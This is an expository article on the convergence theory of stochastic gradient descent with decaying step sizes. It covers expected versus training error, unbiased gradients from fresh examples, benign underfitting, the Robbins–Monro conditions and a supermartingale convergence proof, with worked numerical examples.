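# Stochastic gradient descent with decaying step sizes: convergence to a local minimum of generalisation error

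## Stochastic gradient descent, training error and expected error

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits the parameters of a model to data. It starts from an initial setting of the parameters, picks one or a few examples at random, computes which small change to the parameters would lower the error on those examples, makes that change, and repeats with other examples. The method dates back to statistics in the early 1950s, and engineers now train almost all neural networks with it or a close variant.

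People want a trained model to have low error on future examples, but each step of SGD uses only examples already in hand. Stochastic approximation, the branch of mathematics that studies iterations driven by noisy measurements, connects these steps to the error on future examples for a version of SGD whose steps get smaller over time.

### The update

A loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly a model with parameters θ, a list of numbers, does on a single example z. For a model that predicts a number, a common loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, but the loss can be anything that scores an outcome. Bottou's *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations* gives the example of a network that reads ZIP codes on envelopes. The loss is the money spent delivering the letter, which is lowest when the network reads the code correctly and higher when the post office has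 to catch a mistake and reroute the envelope.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough move the opposite way lowers the loss on that example. SGD makes this move again and again:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η_t g_t

Here θ(t) is the setting before step t, and η_t is the positive step size, or learning rate. The vector g_t is an estimate of the gradient of the average of ℓ over many examples. In the simplest case, it is ∇ℓ(θ(t), z_t) for one randomly drawn example z_t.

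In practice, g_t is usually the mean of the gradients on several examples, called a mini-batch. *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks* (Bottou, 1991) already described "small batches" as common. The same convergence theory applies to single examples and mini-batches, because averaging b independent gradients divides the noise variance by b without changing the mean.

Batch gradient descent, the alternative to SGD, computes the gradient over the whole training set before every step. Bottou argues against it using the extreme case of a training set that consists of two copies of a smaller set. In one pass over this data, batch gradient descent computes every gradient twice to take a single step, while SGD makes as much progress as it would in two passes over the smaller set. Real data sets rarely consist of exact copies, but large ones contain many near-repetitions, so SGD avoids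 redundant computation in the same way.

### Two errors

Suppose the examples come from some source with a fixed probability distribution. The expected error of θ is its average loss on a new example from that source:

F(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)]

Other names for it are expected risk and population risk. Outside of toy problems nobody can compute F, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the training error, or empirical risk, the average loss on the n examples already used for training:

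F_n(θ) = (1/n) [ℓ(θ, z_1) + … + ℓ(θ, z_n)]

For classification, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected error is then the probability that the model mislabels a new example, and the training error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels.

The training error and the expected error usually have their minima in different places. An online textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, illustrates this with two invented curves over a single parameter x. The expected error is x·cos(πx), and the training error is the same curve with a ripple, 0.2·cos(5πx), added to imitate the unevenness of a finite sample. Near x = 1 the ripple lowers the training error, which reaches its minimum of about −1.21 at x ≈ 1.02 (the errors can be negative because the curves are only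 illustrative). The expected error there is about −1.02, and its own minimum is about −1.05, near x = 1.09. Someone who minimised the training error perfectly would therefore stop slightly short of the best setting and would also think the model better than it is.

The same update optimises F if each z_t is a fresh example, and F_n if each z_t is picked at random from a fixed training set. A fresh example is one drawn independently of everything that has shaped the current parameters.

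### The running example: estimating a mean

One problem is simple enough to follow by hand. A source produces numbers z with mean μ and variance σ², and the task is to estimate μ. The model is a single parameter θ with the loss ½(θ − z)². To get the expected error, write θ − z as (θ − μ) − (z − μ) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because z − μ does, and what remains is

F(θ) = ½(θ − μ)² + ½σ²

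This is a parabola with its lowest point at θ = μ. No choice of θ can remove the second term, because it comes from the variation in the numbers themselves. The training error is a parabola of the same shape, ½(θ − z̄)² + ½s², with its lowest point at θ = z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the n training numbers and s² is their average squared distance from z̄.

The gradient of the loss is θ − z, so the SGD update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η_t (z_t − θ(t)). Each step moves the estimate a fraction η_t of the way towards the latest number. Suppose μ = 10, σ² = 4, the step sizes are η_t = 1/t, and the first three draws are 12, 9 and 12. The first step has size 1, so it moves θ to 12 whatever its starting value. The second moves θ half the way to 9, giving 10.5. The third moves it a third of the way to 12, giving 11, which is the mean of the three numbers.

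At θ = 11 the training error is 1.0 and the expected error is 2.5. The lowest possible expected error is 2.0, at the true mean. So the estimate's training error is lower than even the true mean's expected error, which is typical of small samples.

### Two meanings of "generalisation error"

The generalisation gap, 1.5 in the example just given, is the expected error minus the training error. Sources use "generalization error" to mean different things. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses it for the expected error itself, while *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) uses it for the expected error minus the training error. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives "generalization error" and "generalization gap" as two names for that difference, and *The Method of Gaps* (2024) notes that generalization error is often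 defined as the average of the difference.

Confusing the two senses of "generalisation error" can make a bad choice of θ look good. Suppose someone picks θ = 100 in the running example without looking at any data. The training data didn't influence the choice, so the gap between expected and training error is zero on average, but the expected error is ½·90² + 2 = 4,052. The convergence theory of SGD on fresh examples is about the expected error F. From here on, "generalisation error" means F, and the difference between F and the training error is called the generalisation gap.

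### Minima, saddles and plateaus

A point is a global minimum of F if F is no lower anywhere else. It is a local minimum if F is no lower anywhere within some small distance of it. Every global minimum is therefore a local minimum, but not every local minimum is global.

The curve x·cos(πx), drawn from x = −1 to x = 2, has a shallow valley near x = −0.27, where it reaches about −0.18, and a deep one near x = 1.09. A small hill with its top near x = 0.27 separates them. Someone who starts at x = 0 and takes only small steps downhill goes left and ends in the shallow valley. Starting at x = 0.5, on the other side of the hill, leads to the deep one. The slope is zero at the bottom of both valleys, so it can't be used there to tell whether another valley exists.

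The top of the hill also has zero slope. Any point where the gradient of F is zero is called a stationary point, and minima are only one kind. The curve x³ has a stationary point at x = 0, where it flattens and then keeps rising. With two parameters there can also be a saddle point, such as the origin on the surface x² − y². There the surface curves up along x, like a saddle from front to back, and down along y, where the rider's legs go. Plain gradient descent that starts exactly on the line y = 0 converges to the origin. If it starts slightly to one side, its distance from the line grows at every step and it continues downhill away from the origin.

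Second derivatives, or curvatures, distinguish most of these cases. If the curvature at a stationary point is positive in every direction, the point is a local minimum. If it is negative in every direction, the point is a local maximum, and if it is positive in some directions and negative in others, the point is a saddle. Zero curvature is not enough to classify a point, as x³ shows. A stationary point with negative curvature in at least one direction is called a strict saddle, even if it is a local maximum. The function x² − y² has a strict saddle at the origin, but x³ does not. In the running example, the curvature is 1 everywhere and the only stationary point is the minimum at μ.

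Plateaus cause a different problem. The curve tanh(x) levels off on both sides, and at x = 4 its slope is about 0.0013, so a gradient step with a step size of 0.1 moves x by only about 0.00013. The slope keeps shrinking further out but never reaches zero, so parameters can drift outwards without limit as the gradient fades.

### From dose finding to learning machines

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, posed a problem about experiments. An experimenter can set a level x and observe a noisy response whose average, M(x), is an unknown function. The aim is to find the level at which M(x) equals a given target α. Their rule sets each new level from the last response y_n:

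x(n+1) = x(n) + a_n (α − y_n)

One of their applications was bioassay, where each trial shows only whether a subject responded. To find the dose to which half of subjects respond, one sets α = ½ and scores a response as 1 and no response as 0. The rule then lowers the dose by a_n/2 when a subject responds and raises it by a_n/2 when the subject doesn't. Robbins and Monro proved that with a_n = 1/n, or any sequence of a similar type, the average squared distance from the right level goes to zero. They also allowed for averaging r observations at the same level before each move, which amounts to using a mini-batch.

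Minimising a function F is a special case, because the derivative is zero at a minimum. Let M be the derivative of F, let y_n be a noisy measurement of M, and set α = 0. The rule becomes x(n+1) = x(n) − a_n y_n, which is SGD. The 1951 theorem required M to lie below the target on one side of the solution and above it on the other. For SGD, that means a single parameter and a single valley, as in the running example. Weissmann recounts that Blum strengthened the conclusion in 1954 from convergence on average to convergence with probability one. Results for functions with many parameters and many valleys came later.

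Early learning machines used updates of this form, sometimes without the theory. Bottou shows that the adjustment rule of Widrow and Hoff's Adaline, a classifier from 1960, is SGD on a squared loss, and that the rule of Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron is SGD on a different loss. Amari (1967), in *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers*, proved that when the average risk has a single minimum, a linear classifier's weights converge to the best ones even if no linear boundary separates the classes. Amari (1993), in *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method*, described backpropagation as a type of the stochastic descent method known in the 1960s, and cited an earlier paper of his that proposed the method for general multilayer networks.

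The origin of the idea that learning is simply the minimisation of expected error is less certain. Bottou takes it from Tsypkin's books of 1971 and 1973, and Vapnik's later work made it popular. When asked where it came from, Vapnik could only say that "someone wrote this on the blackboard during a seminar", as Bottou reports in *Stochastic Learning*, the text of a 2003 lecture. Bottou's 1991 paper stated a convergence theorem that does not require the error to have a single valley, and the later *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations* gives a full proof.

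### The central claim

Suppose that each gradient estimate is unbiased and comes from fresh examples out of an unchanging source, that F is smooth and bounded below, that the noise in the estimates does not grow too fast as the parameters grow, and that far from the origin the gradient pushes the parameters back. Suppose also that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with η_t = 1/t. Bottou proves that, almost surely (with probability one over the random draw of examples), the expected error F(θ(t)) then converges and the gradient of F at θ(t) tends to zero. Weissmann proves a weaker result without assuming the push back towards the origin. F(θ(t)) still converges, but the proof shows only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. Neither result guarantees a global minimum, or even a local one, since saddles and maxima also have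 zero gradient. Saddles and maxima are usually unstable under noise, so SGD usually ends at a local minimum, but ruling them out requires a further assumption about the noise.

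## Why fresh examples give the gradient of future error

The central claim requires gradient estimates that are unbiased: their average, given the current parameters, has to equal the gradient of F. That gradient is as unknown as F itself, but a single fresh example supplies an unbiased estimate of it:

E[∇ℓ(θ(t), z_t) | past] = ∇F(θ(t))

"Past" stands for the starting point and all examples used before step t, so the average runs only over the new example z_t. The proof first treats θ as a constant and exchanges an average with a derivative. It then uses the independence of z_t to justify treating θ(t) as a constant.

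### Exchanging the average and the derivative

F(θ) is the average of ℓ(θ, z) over z. SGD uses the gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z), whose average over z equals ∇F(θ) if we can swap the derivative and the average. We can swap them if only finitely many different examples can occur, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. We can also swap them in the running example, where the gradient θ − z averages to θ − μ, the derivative of F.

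The exchange of gradient and expectation fails for losses that jump. Suppose z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 if z < θ and 0 otherwise. Then F(θ) = θ for θ between 0 and 1, so its slope there is 1. But for any given z, the loss is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and SGD would never move. The loss that counts wrong labels has the same problem, which is why people train classifiers on smoother substitutes.

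Bottou gives a sufficient condition for exchanging the derivative and the average. Near each θ, the loss on example z must change no faster than some slope Φ(z), which can differ between examples but must have a finite average. A loss that jumps violates this because no finite slope bounds the change. Kinks are allowed as long as the parameters have zero probability of landing exactly on one. For example, the loss |θ − z| has slope +1 when z is below θ and −1 when z is above. If z has a continuous distribution, the average slope is the probability that z is below θ minus the probability that it is above, which equals the derivative of the average loss. Bottou applies the condition to the perceptron and to K-means, a clustering method, both of which have losses with kinks.

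### Why the example has to be new

During a run, θ(t) is random because it depends on the examples drawn so far. Given those examples, θ(t) is known, and a fresh z_t still has its original distribution. We can therefore average over z_t as if θ(t) were a constant, and the first step applies. Weissmann remarks that the literature often uses this fact without comment, although it needs a proof, and gives one. The proof starts with simple events, where independence means that probabilities multiply, and extends the result to general functions by sums and limits.

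The three draws from the running example show how reuse breaks the argument. After 12, 9 and 12, the estimate is θ = 11, while the true mean is 10. On a fresh number the gradient averages 11 − 10 = 1, so the next step moves θ down towards 10 on average. If the next number is instead one of the three old ones, picked at random, the possible gradients are −1, 2 and −1, which average to zero. θ already equals the mean of the old numbers, and they contain no further information about where the true mean lies.

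The step size must not depend on the new example either. Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization*, allow step sizes that depend on the run so far, but only if the algorithm fixes η_t before it receives the gradient at step t. Otherwise the step sizes could systematically give some examples more weight than others, even though each gradient on its own is unbiased.

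Examples collected in advance can still be fresh. If someone collects n independent examples and uses each once, every example is independent of the parameters when it is used. Shuffling the examples first preserves this independence, provided the shuffle ignores their contents, but sorting them by label would break it. To keep the examples fresh, the run has to end after n single-example steps. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) associates this limit with the name "one-pass SGD".

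### The same calculation on a fixed data set

Suppose SGD instead draws each example at random from a fixed set of n, putting it back every time. Weissmann treats the set itself as a source that produces each of its members with probability 1/n. The average loss under that source is the training error F_n, so the same derivation gives

E[∇ℓ(θ(t), z_t) | past, data set] = ∇F_n(θ(t))

With fresh examples, the estimate is also unbiased, but for the gradient of the expected error rather than the training error. In the lecture notes *SGD and Generalization*, Kakade proves an error bound for SGD on a fixed training set, then restates it word for word for fresh samples, with the expected error in place of the training error.

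### Ten numbers

We can see how far apart the two errors are by drawing ten numbers from a source with variance σ² = 1 and setting θ to their mean z̄, where the training error is lowest.

- The training error at z̄ is half the average squared distance of the ten numbers from their own mean. On average that squared distance is σ²(1 − 1/10) = 0.9, because the mean has adjusted to these very numbers. The average training error is therefore 0.45.
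- The expected error at z̄ is ½(z̄ − μ)² + ½σ². The average of (z̄ − μ)² is σ²/10 = 0.1, so the average expected error is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55.

The training error is too optimistic by 0.1 on average.

One pass of SGD with step sizes 1/t ends at the same z̄, but one can get its expected error without mentioning the training error at all. Let e_t be the average squared distance from μ after t numbers. The update keeps a fraction 1 − 1/t of the old deviation and adds 1/t of a new, independent one, so

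e_t = (1 − 1/t)² e_(t−1) + (1/t)² σ²

This gives e_1 = 1, e_2 = 0.5, and in general e_t = 1/t. After ten numbers, e_10 = 0.1 and the expected error is 0.55.

Independence also makes it possible to measure expected error during the run. The loss on a fresh example, recorded before the update that uses it, has average F(θ(t)) given the past. After the update, the parameters have moved in response to the example, so its loss no longer has this average. In one-pass training, a log of pre-update losses is therefore a noisy record of expected error, whereas scoring the final parameters on all the old examples gives the training error.

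### A bound for convex problems

For convex F, the identity leads in a few lines to a guarantee. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, which rules out separate valleys. Let θ* minimise F, let R be a bound on the distance from the starting point to θ*, and let B be a bound on the length of every gradient. With a constant step size η, squaring the update gives

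‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ(t) − θ*‖² − 2η g_t·(θ(t) − θ*) + η²B²

Average over the new example, given the past. The identity turns g_t into ∇F(θ(t)), and convexity ensures that ∇F(θ(t))·(θ(t) − θ*) is at least the excess error F(θ(t)) − F(θ*). So on average each step reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least 2η times the current excess error, minus η²B². The squared distance starts at R² or less and can't fall below zero, which limits how much excess error the run can accumulate. Over T steps the average excess error is at most

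R²/(2ηT) + ηB²/2

Setting η = R/(B√T) makes this bound RB/√T. (Kakade's notes give a step size √2 times as large, which raises the bound by about 6%.) By convexity again, the average of all the parameter settings visited has an expected error no higher than the average of their errors, so the bound also holds for the averaged setting. With R = B = 1 and 10,000 fresh examples, the averaged setting's expected error is on average within 0.01 of the minimum.

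Nemirovski and Yudin showed in 1983 that no method can guarantee a better rate than 1/√n over all problems of this kind, as *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) recounts. The guarantee assumes that T is fixed in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues warn that it does not automatically carry over to a run that someone watches and stops when it looks good, since a lucky fluctuation may trigger the stop.

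The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Minimising the training error, the more familiar route to low expected error, has no such guarantee in general. Its analysis usually relies on an inequality in Weissmann's notes, which bounds the excess expected error of the minimiser of F_n by twice the largest difference between F_n and F anywhere. With many parameters, that difference can stay large. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a convex problem by Feldman with d parameters and at most d/6 training examples. With probability above one half, some parameter setting reaches the lowest possible training error, 1/2, but has an expected error of 3/4. Other minimisers in the same problem have low expected error, so low training error alone is not enough to identify them.

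### How a single step opens a gap

Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, calculated how much one gradient step separates the two errors. (The "generalization error" of the title is the generalisation gap in the terms used here.) Start from parameters that are independent of the data and take one step of size η along the full gradient of N training examples. Write G for ∇F at the starting point and tr Σ for the total variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all parameters. To leading order in η, the average changes are

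change in expected error = −η‖G‖²

change in training error = −η‖G‖² − η tr Σ/N

The training gradient is G, the gradient of the generalisation error, plus noise specific to the N training examples. A step against this noise lowers the error on those examples but, to first order, has no average effect on the error on new examples. The gap between the two errors therefore grows by η tr Σ/N on average, where η is the step size and Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients.

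In the running example the formula is exact. One full-batch step from any starting point chosen without looking at the data widens the average gap by ησ²/N. With η = 1 the step reaches the sample mean, and with N = 10 and σ² = 1 the gap is 0.1, the same as the difference between 0.55 and 0.45.

The calculation covers only one step on any given batch because, as *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* points out, the starting parameters have to be independent of the training data. This independence lasts until training reuses an example. Roberts adds that once the average gradients on training and test data differ, the change in the gap gains another term that depends on the difference.

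### Benign underfitting

One-pass SGD can bring the expected error close to its minimum without fitting the training examples well, so its success can't in general be explained by a good fit and a small gap between training and expected error. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) proves this by constructing convex problems in which one pass over n examples, with the standard step size of order 1/√n, brings the expected error to within order 1/√n of its minimum, while the training error stays above its own minimum by a constant, however large n is. For other step sizes η, the training error exceeds its minimum by at least order η√n or 1/(η√n), whichever is smaller.

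In this construction, an example is a long list of zeros and ones, with ones rare, and the parameters include one number for each position. The main part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector, counting only the positions where the example has a one. A new example has zeros in nearly every position, so the expected error is close to zero for every setting of the parameters. The training error is large only if the parameters have large values in positions where the training examples happen to have ones.

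Each example is a list of zeros and ones, long enough that at every step some position has held a one in all the examples so far. A second part of the loss marks such positions in extra parameters and has a kink that allows a gradient pointing along one of them. SGD follows this gradient and sets the parameter at that position to −η. Later examples very probably have a zero there, so later steps don't undo the change. After n steps, about n positions hold −η, so the parameter vector has length about η√n. Many of the training examples have ones in a good share of these positions, so the training error is also of order η√n. At η = 1/√n this is a constant, although the training error was zero at the starting point, where all parameters are zero.

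Later work has removed most of what could make this result seem very contrived. The original proof needs a number of parameters exponential in n, and it lets an adversary choose which of several valid slopes SGD uses at a kink. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) reduced the number of parameters to roughly n² and allowed any choice of slope, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced the number to roughly n. Decaying step sizes don't prevent the effect. For losses with curvature of at least λ in every direction and steps of 1/(λt), Koren and colleagues still found a gap of order 1/(λ√n), which is a constant when λ is of order 1/√n. The kinks matter more, because for smooth convex losses one pass with standard step sizes leaves a gap of only order 1/√n, a result Koren and colleagues recount from earlier work by Hardt, Recht and Singer.

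With larger steps the effect also appears in smooth problems as ordinary as linear regression. Ranade and Sahai studied a stylised case with 100 training examples in which every example shares one informative direction and also has a large irrelevant component of its own, at right angles to all the others. They scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero scores 1. Their formulas give these values after one pass from zero:

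| Step size | Training error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 23.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Choosing the step size by training error would give the wrong one. All the training labels are 1, but after the run with larger steps the model's predictions on the training examples range from about 2 to 11. Each update overshoots on the example it uses, multiplying the residual there by about −9. The overshoot lies along that example's irrelevant component, so it doesn't affect fresh examples, whose residual shrinks by 2% per step. Roberts's formula gives the opposite sign, with training error falling too far, because it drops terms of order η², which dominate when steps are this large.

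The training examples in this model are idealised and follow a slightly different distribution from the test examples, so the model illustrates the mechanism rather than the identity. Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists in a companion paper that draws both training and test examples from the same distribution.

Koren and colleagues show that when every single loss is convex, the lowest training error is on average at most 4BD/√n below the lowest expected error, where D is the diameter of the allowed region and B again bounds the gradients. The expected error after one pass therefore can't exceed the training error by more than order 1/√n. If only the average F is convex, the training error can be far below the expected error. They built a problem of this kind in which SGD overfits the training set. The one-pass bound still holds there, since its proof uses only the convexity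 of F.

Koren and colleagues let SGD take n steps on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the fixed set. Each estimate is then unbiased for the training gradient, and the training error is low. The expected error also reaches the optimal rate, with an excess of at most 10BD/√n, because many of the draws are still fresh examples. Even the last of the n draws has a probability of about 37% of being new. The guarantee is for an average of the parameters that gives more weight to the early steps, when repeats are rarest. Sampling without replacement has the same rate for expected error but may not fit the training set.

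Most results in learning theory bound expected error by the sum of the training error and the gap between training and expected error. This bound remains true for one-pass SGD, but it isn't useful in the problems of Koren and colleagues, where both terms stay constant as the number of examples n grows while the expected error shrinks like 1/√n. Vansover-Hager and colleagues conclude that only the direct argument from independent examples explains the first pass, and that this argument stops working once a second pass begins.

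## Why noisy steps go downhill, and why they must shrink

An unbiased gradient estimate points in the right direction on average, but each SGD step moves the parameters a finite distance along that noisy estimate. On a curved surface, the curvature can offset some or all of the expected decrease in error, which limits how large the steps can be.

### The one-step inequality

Call F smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

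‖∇F(θ′) − ∇F(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖

In the running example the gradient is θ − μ, so L = 1. Smoothness limits how far F can rise above its tangent. Walk in a straight line from θ to θ + v. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Ls‖v‖, so the slope along the walk exceeds the starting slope by at most Ls‖v‖². Adding up this excess from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

F(θ + v) ≤ F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·v + (L/2)‖v‖²

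An SGD step has v = −ηg. Now average over the fresh example, given the past. The estimate g averages to ∇F(θ), so the middle term becomes −η‖∇F(θ)‖². The squared length of g averages to ‖∇F(θ)‖² + σ², where the noise variance σ² is the average squared distance of g from its own mean. The result is

E[F(θ(t+1)) | past] ≤ F(θ(t)) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(θ(t))‖² + (L/2)η²σ²

Weissmann describes this estimate as the central technical step in the analysis of SGD, and almost everything below uses it.

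The product η‖∇F‖² is how much an SGD step would lower F on average if the slope stayed constant. The factor 1 − Lη/2 allows for the slope flattening or even reversing during the step. If η is above 2/L, the inequality doesn't guarantee any decrease in F, even without noise. The last term accounts for the noise, which adds a random displacement with average squared length η²σ². These displacements raise F on average where the surface curves upwards, whereas on a constant slope the increases and decreases in F would cancel.

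Progress is proportional to η and the cost of noise to η², so small enough steps lower F on average wherever the gradient is not zero. Rearranging the inequality, the average decrease is guaranteed if

η < 2‖∇F‖² / (L(‖∇F‖² + σ²))

With L = 1, ‖∇F‖² = 0.04 and σ² = 1, the step-size limit is 0.08/1.04, or about 0.077. If the squared gradient falls to 0.0004, the limit falls to about 0.0008, and at a stationary point it is zero. A step size that works far from a minimum therefore becomes too large close to it.

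In the running example, F is a parabola with curvature exactly L, so the inequality is an equality. If σ² = 1 and θ is 0.2 above μ, the squared gradient is 0.04. On average, a step of size 0.05 then lowers F by 0.0007, while a step of size 0.1 raises it by 0.0012.

A single step can go uphill even when the average step goes downhill. In this example θ moves towards each new number, so it moves away from μ whenever that number lies above θ. If the numbers have a normal distribution, this happens about 42% of the time, and a smaller step size doesn't make it less frequent. θ still goes downhill overall because the downhill steps are more frequent and, on average, longer.

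To make individual steps reliable one has to average more examples. McAllester (2017), in *An SGD Progress Theorem*, works out how many. Suppose no single example's gradient is further than b from the mean gradient, and let δ be the acceptable probability of failure. Then progress per example is best with a step size of 1/(2L) and a mini-batch of

k = (2γ/‖ĝ‖)², where γ = b(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

Here ĝ is the mini-batch gradient. With b = 1 and δ = 0.05, k is about 1,200 for a gradient of length 0.2 and about 119,000 for one of length 0.02. Reliable descent near a minimum therefore requires a very large k, but shrinking the steps achieves convergence without it. McAllester warns that guaranteed progress may not be desirable if SGD is useful partly because it explores.

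### What a fixed step leaves behind

Suppose the step size stays at η forever instead of shrinking like 1/t. In the running example, the earlier formula for e_t, the mean squared distance from μ, then becomes

e_t = (1 − η)² e_(t−1) + η²σ²

Setting e_t = e_(t−1) gives the level at which it settles:

ησ²/(2 − η)

For η = 0.1 this is σ²/19, or about 0.053σ². The plain mean of 19 numbers has the same mean squared distance from μ. So SGD with this step size never does better than a mean of 19 numbers, even after a million steps. The estimate keeps moving because each new number gets a tenth of the total weight, while the weight on older numbers shrinks towards zero.

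A smaller fixed step lowers the floor but takes longer to reach it. With η = 0.01 the floor is σ²/199, but the starting error's contribution to the mean squared distance takes about 229 steps to fall by a factor of 100, compared with 22 at η = 0.1.

The one-step inequality gives a similar floor for any smooth F that has a lower bound. Let F* be the greatest lower bound, suppose the noise variance is at most σ² everywhere, and take η ≤ 1/L, so that 1 − Lη/2 is at least ½. Adding the inequality over T steps makes the successive values of F cancel, and the average of ‖∇F‖² over the run is at most

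2(F(θ(1)) − F*)/(ηT) + Lησ²

A longer run shrinks only the first term. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, note that with persistent noise and a constant step size the parameters do not converge. They also ran SGD 1,000 times on the Shekel function, a standard test problem, with 500 parameters. Runs with a constant step size were ahead at first but soon stalled. Runs with steps proportional to 1/n, where n counts the steps, overtook them and ended two to four orders of magnitude closer to the limiting value than runs with constant steps or steps proportional to 1/√n.

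### The Robbins–Monro conditions

If the steps have to shrink, they can shrink too quickly or too slowly. The classical conditions put a limit on each side:

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 + … = ∞

η_1² + η_2² + η_3² + … < ∞

The first condition prevents SGD from stopping short of a minimum. If the step sizes had a finite sum S and no gradient were longer than G, the gradients could move the parameters by at most GS in total, even if the nearest minimum was farther away. The second condition limits the damage from noise. The noise terms in the one-step inequality add up to (L/2)σ² times the sum of the squared steps. With steps 1/t and L = σ² = 1, this total is 0.82 over an infinite run. Steps after the first 1,000 contribute only 0.0005 of that, so late noise can't undo much of the progress already made.

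The table compares three decaying step sizes with a constant one. The last column gives the mean squared distance from μ in the running example after a million steps.

| Step size | Sum over a million steps | Sum of squares | Distance² from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14.4, no limit | 1.64, finite limit | 0.000001σ² |
| 1/t² | 1.64, finite limit | 1.08, finite limit | 0.29σ² |
| 1/√t | 1,999, no limit | 14.4, no limit | 0.0005σ² |
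| 0.1 | 100,000, no limit | 10,000, no limit | 0.053σ² |

Of the step sizes 1/t and 1/t², only 1/t meets both conditions. With 1/t², the steps shrink so fast that even a million further numbers can hardly change the estimate. It approaches a fixed weighted average of the data, with weight 1/2 on the first number, 1/6 on the second, 1/12 on the third and 1/(k(k+1)) on the k-th.

The estimate still approaches μ with steps of 1/√t, even though they fail the second condition. The two conditions are sufficient for convergence under the usual assumptions, but the second isn't necessary. In the running example, the pull towards μ removes old noise as new noise arrives, but the total above counts all the noise as if none were removed.

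Robbins and Monro already assumed in 1951 that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. They stated the other condition in a different but equivalent form, requiring that the ratios of each step size to the sum of all earlier ones add up to infinity. The ratio came from their proof, which assumed bounded responses. The level x could therefore move from its starting point by at most a multiple of the sum of the steps so far, and they needed the average response to be informative over that whole range. Weissmann associates the modern pair of conditions with Blum's 1954 proof.

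### Adding up the steps

The one-step inequality is about averages, and it allows F to rise. To get from there to the behaviour of a single infinite run, Weissmann uses a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund. It concerns a random quantity V_t that is never negative and satisfies

E[V_(t+1) | past] ≤ (1 + a_t)V_t + b_t − d_t

where a_t, b_t and d_t are non-negative and depend only on the past. Think of b_t as an expected deposit, d_t as an expected withdrawal and a_t as a rate of interest. If the a_t and the b_t each have a finite sum, then almost surely V_t converges to a finite limit and the withdrawals d_t have a finite sum too.

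The proof has four steps.

1. Remove the interest by dividing V_t by (1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)…(1 + a_(t−1)), and the deposits and withdrawals by the matching products. The products stay bounded because the a_t have a finite sum.
2. Let M_t be the rescaled V_t, plus all rescaled withdrawals so far, minus all rescaled deposits so far. Given the past, the average of M_(t+1) is no higher than M_t. A random sequence with this property is a supermartingale.
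3. Apply a theorem of Doob, by which a supermartingale with a fixed lower bound converges almost surely. M_t can't fall below minus the total of the deposits. If that total is finite but has no fixed bound, one stops the process when the deposits pass some level, applies Doob's theorem, and then raises the level.
4. Since M_t and the sum of the deposits both converge, so does the rescaled V_t plus the sum of the withdrawals. The sum of the withdrawals can only grow, and it can't grow forever because V_t is never negative. It therefore converges, and so does V_t.

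For intuition about why Doob's theorem holds, suppose the sequence rose from below 1 to above 2 infinitely often. A gambler who bought whenever it was below 1 and sold whenever it was above 2 would make an unlimited profit with limited losses, which is impossible if no bet has a positive expected gain.

For SGD, V_t is F(θ(t)) − F*. Weissmann assumes that F is smooth and bounded below, that its average value at the starting point is finite, and that the noise variance at θ is at most c(1 + F(θ) − F*) for some constant c. The noise may therefore grow with the error. A fixed bound σ² would fail even for linear regression with one parameter and loss ½(θx − y)², because the gradient x(θx − y) varies more between examples when θ is far from its best value. Weissmann's bound holds in this example as long as the inputs x aren't too heavy-tailed, because the noise variance and F both grow with the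 square of that distance.

Substituting this noise into the one-step inequality gives

a_t = b_t = cLη_t²/2

d_t = η_t(1 − Lη_t/2)‖∇F(θ(t))‖²

The first few d_t might be negative if the early steps are large, but we can start the argument once η_t is below 1/L. The second Robbins–Monro condition makes the sums of a_t and b_t finite, so F(θ(t)) converges almost surely, and the sum of η_t‖∇F(θ(t))‖² is finite.

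If ‖∇F‖² stayed above some positive number ε from some step onwards, that sum would be at least ε times the sum of the remaining step sizes, which is infinite by the first condition. So ‖∇F‖² must fall below ε again and again, for every ε > 0. In other words, the lower limit of ‖∇F(θ(t))‖ is zero.

Robbins and Monro's proof had the same structure. They tracked the squared distance from the solution, averaged over runs. Each step adds a noise term multiplied by a_n² and subtracts a progress term multiplied by a_n. Because they worked with this average from the start, their conclusion was also about an average.

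In the running example, this is enough to show that θ converges to μ. The gradient is θ − μ, so θ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to μ, which brings F close to its minimum. Since F converges, its limit must be that minimum, so θ must converge to μ. Weissmann extends the argument to every strongly convex F, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For other functions, the limit of F may differ from run to run. On the curve x·cos(πx), for instance, it could be the value at the bottom of either valley.

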